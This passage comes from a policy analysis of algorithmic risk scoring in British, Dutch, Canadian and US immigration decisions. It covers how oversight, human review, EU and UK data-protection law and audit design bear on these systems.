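| Information request | British marriage tool | Failure rates by nationality | No change traceable to the request | Over three years to the last ruling |
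| Leak | Dutch visa profiles | The system's existence and two risk profiles | Ministers answered questions; the profiles stayed | About a year to the fullest answers |
| Internal privacy officer | Dutch visa profiles | Doubts about the legal basis | Ministry got a second opinion and carried on | 14 months to that opinion |
| Inspector | British visa streaming tool | Refusal rates and workloads for each colour | Home Office rejected the advice on confirmation bias | Tool ran for three more years |
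| Outside audit | Dutch visa profiles | The thresholds and the Yemeni disparity | Ministry promised monitoring | Seven years after launch |
| Impact assessment | Canadian visa triage | The department's own rating of the risks | No known change | Nearly four years after launch |
| Public register | Dutch visa profiles | A general description | No known change | System began in 2017; entry current in March 2025 |
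| Human review | ICE's detention score | How often supervisors overrode it | ICE rewrote the rules to fit its supervisors | A year after national launch |
| Human review | Canadian visa triage | 99 per cent agreement in blind checks | No known change | Daily from launch |

Only the British lawsuit made an agency stop using its system. The claimants filed it in June 2020, according to *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020), and the Home Office stopped using the system about two months later.

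ICE's count of how often its supervisors overrode the tool led most directly to changes in the scoring rules. But ICE was adjusting the tool to match the decisions of staff who were mostly stricter than the tool. Oversight can therefore change a system without bringing it closer to the law.

The comparison is rough because it leaves out systems that nobody has exposed, and because a change that follows a check may have another cause. For instance, the Home Office dropped its tool during the pandemic, when replacing it was convenient.

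### Disclosure, a changed process and a remedy

Information requests and leaks revealed more about what the systems measured than the official assessments did, but they took longer than an agency needs to edit its software. ICE agreed to hand over its scoring rules in January 2017 and removed the release recommendation less than five months later. The Home Office cut its marriage tool's criteria from eight to six while campaigners were still in court over the original list.

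Lawsuits were better at changing a process, though the changes did not always last. The Home Office was using a nationality list again in 2021, with narrower criteria. In New York, lawyers returned to court in 2025, alleging that releases had almost stopped.

Remedies for people already affected were even rarer. The announced terms of the British suspension covered future applications. In Canada, the Federal Court overturned some refusals because of officers' poor reasoning, which helped those applicants but did not change the technology.

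Even a willing agency would find it hard to compensate people for a biased label. Suppose a red rating raised refusals from 46 to 50 per cent among 10,000 applicants. Officials would have refused 5,000 people, about 400 of them because of the rating, but nobody could tell which 400. The agency could offer all 5,000 a free new application, provided it had kept records of their ratings.

### Does an official's final say correct a score?

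The British, Dutch and Canadian governments have defended their systems by pointing out that an official makes every final decision, or at least every decision to refuse. An official's involvement protects people only if officials notice a flawed score and act on what they notice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

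The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Most chose the evaluation. The table gives the share who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher:

| Experiment | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
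| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two experiments, the differences between the algorithm and the consultants could have been due to chance. The civil servants, however, trusted the algorithm significantly less than the consultants. They took part just after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials had used an algorithm to select families for fraud checks and wrongly accused many of them, often people with a migration background. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant.

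The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname. For others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis included only participants of Dutch descent:

| Experiment | Source of the score | Dismissed her: Dutch surname | Dismissed her: Moroccan surname |
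| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among the citizens, 12.3 per cent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence of selective adherence to advice from both algorithms and consultants, because the bias did not differ significantly between the two. Their conclusion about algorithms seems too strong. The overall result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. Nearly all of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point, which is compatible with no bias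 or with a fairly large one.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought they should, especially as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government.

The results are mildly encouraging about human review, but participants had an easier task than immigration officials do. The contradictory evidence was in the same small table as the score, whereas a visa officer may have to phone an employer or read forty pages of bank statements to find it. Participants also encountered the algorithm only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to a system that usually seems right.

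They summarize earlier American research, including Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

Newer studies differ on how much a score influences people. A 2026 field experiment in college admissions found no effect from arbitrary variation in scores, but Hausman found in 2025 that ICE's releases fell by about half when its tool stopped recommending release.

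Selective adherence would be hard to find by testing a score alone. Suppose a score wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups. Officials correct 80 of the mistakes in the first group but only 60 in the second, where the flags match their expectations. A test of the score would show the same number of mistakes in both groups, even though twice as many remain in the second after officials review them.

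### What Dutch agencies could show about human review

In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) examined whether Dutch public bodies' safeguards worked in practice. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, received 36 complete replies, and held group interviews with eleven organisations. Of the 50 that answered a question about whether they used automated risk selection, 22 per cent did and 10 per cent did not know.

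Many of the agencies insisted that selecting a file did not affect how an official then handled it. Drouen and colleagues found that the agencies offered no support for this claim in the interviews and rarely questioned it. The researchers wondered whether officials would look at a file more severely if they knew software had selected it, and recommended studying this. They had not observed any officials at work.

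A few agencies had taken precautions to avoid biasing their staff. One hid the scores from its advisers and added randomly chosen clients to their lists, so an adviser could not tell why a client was there. Another checked random cases partly so that staff would see many people who had done nothing wrong, because it worried that officials who saw only offenders would come to expect offences from everyone.

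Hiding the score may conflict with advice from the Dutch data protection regulator. In 2024 it set five conditions under which agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law:

- The agency has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and bases its selection rules on validated statistical research.
- It checks periodically for discriminatory results.
- Any legal consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
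- Selection has no other significant effects, such as making someone produce documents again and again.
- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the agency announces its decision.

The regulator holds that an official must understand how the selection works and how it influences the decision in order to intervene meaningfully. But an official who knows why the software flagged someone may be more inclined to agree with the flag. An agency could reduce this conflict by showing the score only after the official has recorded a provisional decision, or by having a second official review the selection.

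In Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the cabinet claimed more than the evidence supported. It stated that in the practices studied, meaningful human intervention always came between a risk selection and a decision, but Drouen and colleagues had only the agencies' own statements as evidence for this. The cabinet also stated that interviewees had reported not keeping or sharing the selections. The review had stated only that no such storage or sharing came up in the interviews, and it warned that this did not rule out other significant effects.

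The cabinet accepted that the review was too limited to describe the whole government and that agencies needed better tests for discrimination. It promised research into whether a specific legal basis would protect people better. The agencies interviewed did not mention risk selection in their decisions. The cabinet said it would consider this in its work on administrative law, with an update to parliament due in October 2026.

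### When is a score itself a decision?

In the EU, a person's right to challenge a score can depend on whether the score counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency that says an official always decides is therefore also claiming that this prohibition does not apply.

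The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), rejected a version of that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

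The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising such decisions must include these rights too.

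The ruling relied on a factual finding by the German court that had referred the case, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. That court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. The immigration systems vary widely on this measure:

| System | Output | How often the adverse decision followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German credit score | Score too low | Almost always |
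| ICE's detention score after June 2017 | Detain | Almost always |
| British streaming tool, Croydon visit visas, early 2017 | Red | 51% |
| Dutch visa profiles, March 2023 | Intensive track | 33% |

EU law applies to the Dutch ministry but not to ICE. Even so, a court might well find that ministry officials do not draw strongly on the track assignment, since they approve about two-thirds of applications on the intensive track. The percentages are only a rough guide to how much officials rely on the track. Weak applications would also produce a high refusal rate, and officials who refuse only a third of applicants could still be deciding the doubtful cases by track.

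An applicant could argue instead that the track is itself the decision, because it brings extra questions and waiting time. Dutch lawyers disagree about this. According to Drouen and colleagues, the legal scholar Çapkurt thinks a selection might count as a decision if officials investigate only because of a profiling algorithm. Zwenne, Voorn and Zamani see some merit in both views, but find most support in case law for treating the selection itself as a decision if it significantly affects the person. The regulator has replied that its advice concerned income tax assessments and was not a response to the SCHUFA ruling.

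The court's worry about a gap in protection applies less well to the Dutch ministry, which both builds the profiles and decides the applications. An official who cannot see how a profile works is much like the bank, but the ministry as a whole could explain it. ETIAS resembles the SCHUFA case more closely, because the EU border agency will write the risk indicators and national officials will decide. If those officials refused nearly everyone who matched an indicator, an applicant would have a good argument that the match was the real decision, although the ETIAS rules forbid officials to decide automatically because of a match.

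### What an explanation has to contain

A second ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

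If this duty applied to the Dutch visa profiles, a ministry might have to tell an applicant that she would have been on the regular track with a different nationality. That would reveal the role of nationality, but not necessarily the system's objective. An explanation that only varied her own details could omit her group's refusal rate, because that rate is not information about her personally. An explanation of the "procedure and principles" would be more likely to include it.

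The ruling also limits secrecy by requiring a company that wants to withhold a trade secret to show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A government agency would probably cite border security instead, but a judge or regulator could examine its rules in confidence in the same way.

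Neither ruling prevents a legislature from authorising automated profiling with safeguards. The Dutch exception to Article 22 does not cover decisions based on profiling, so the ministry would probably need a new law if a court found that its tracks were such decisions.

### Britain's looser rule

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law on 5 February 2026, but does not apply to decisions taken before then. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

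According to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, people subject to a significant, solely automated decision still have the right to receive information about it, make representations, challenge it and obtain human intervention. Law enforcement bodies can withhold these safeguards for limited reasons, such as national security, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

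These rights may not cover the Home Office's triage tools. The department says officials decide visa applications, review every fail from the marriage tool and accept or reject each enforcement recommendation. A claimant would have to show that this involvement was not meaningful. British courts also do not have to follow EU rulings made since the end of 2020, so they could decide that a score is not a decision even if officials rely heavily on it.

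The Information Commissioner's Office began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft requires organisations to give people information specific to the decision about them. But an organisation must first decide whether its decisions are solely automated, and the Home Office has an interest in concluding that its decisions are not.

### What an audit needs

An audit can detect a wrong objective only if it compares the system with something other than past decisions. For visas, that could be whether people left on time, which Canadian and EU exit records can now show. For detention, it could be whether released people attended court. None of the main tests so far met this condition:

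| Test | Outcome it used | Random assignment or hidden labels | Access to the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigmaRed's audit of the Dutch profiles | Officials' refusals | No | Yes |
| Dutch ministry's experiment | Officials' decisions | Random labels on invented applications | Not needed |
| Canada's daily checks | Officers' decisions | Hidden labels | Yes |
| Hausman's study of ICE | Detention decisions | Neither, but a sudden change in the rules | Partial |

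Exit records alone still say nothing about the people whom officials refused. An agency can learn something about them by deciding at random who gets extra scrutiny. Suppose it takes 40,000 applications that match its risk profiles, examines half of them closely and gives the other half an ordinary check:

| | Close examination | Ordinary check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
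| Refused | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| Admitted and later overstayed | 360 | 400 |

The two halves should contain about the same number of would-be overstayers, because they were split at random. Close examination led to 800 more refusals and 40 fewer overstays. If it only adds refusals and never leads to the approval of an application that would otherwise be refused, about 40 of those 800 people would have overstayed and 760 would have left on time. Allowing for chance, the number who would have overstayed could be as high as about 95, but that still leaves roughly 700 people who were refused and would have left on time. Some of these refusals might be lawful anyway, for example if the applicant could not pay for the trip, but the agency would know what its profiles were achieving.

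An agency can answer a narrower question, how much the label sways officials, by hiding it on some files and comparing the decisions. This needs fewer cases. To detect a rise in refusals from 14 to 18 per cent, an agency would need about 1,300 applications in each group. The Dutch ministry handles nearly half a million a year, so it could probably run such a test in months. The test would have to use real applications, which the ministry's earlier experiment did not, and officials would have to decide labelled and unlabelled files under the same conditions.

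Marriage investigations are harder to audit because no exit record shows whether a couple's relationship was genuine, and British law does not allow officials to investigate couples at random without reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Home Office could still withhold the tool's result from the investigators who judge the couples it refers. Having investigators also judge a random sample of couples who passed would help more, but would probably require the couples' consent or a change in the law.

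The auditor also needs the rules, the thresholds and, for a machine-learned model, the outcome developers trained it to predict. A study of results can show that a system flags too many people of one nationality, but without the rules it may not show whether the cause is the target, a feature such as place of application, or the officials. The Selectiviteitsscan, a Dutch testing method, can separate some of these causes because it also measures inequality in selections made by people, as Ministerie van BZK notes.

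Finally, the agency should not be able to discard the findings. The Dutch ministry rejected the government IT guild's report and then chose the next auditor. But auditors can be wrong, so making every finding binding would be unwise. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor, publish the full report and order changes, and the agency could appeal to a court. EU law already gives courts full powers to review privacy regulators' binding decisions.

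### Cost, security and gaming

Random checks take staff away from cases that look more suspicious. One Dutch agency told Drouen and colleagues that random checks were neither practical nor efficient, but were necessary to counter bias. This objection is strongest when an agency adds random low-risk files to its officials' workload. Giving some flagged applicants only an ordinary check, as in the invented visa experiment, would save staff time but allow more overstays, 40 in that experiment.

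Security is a good reason to limit the experiment. An agency could exclude anyone who matches a terrorism watchlist or has used a forged passport, and randomise only among people flagged by a statistical profile. The agency knows little about these people individually, so treating some of them normally sacrifices less security. An agency that still considers this too dangerous could begin with hidden labels, which it can use without reducing the checks on anyone.

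Several Dutch agencies also worried that people who knew the selection criteria would evade supervision. But an applicant who learns that a visa profile counts past refusals has no obvious way to cheat it. An auditor can confidentially examine criteria that are easy to fake, and the agency can publish which outcome its system predicts, and how well, without publishing the traits it uses.
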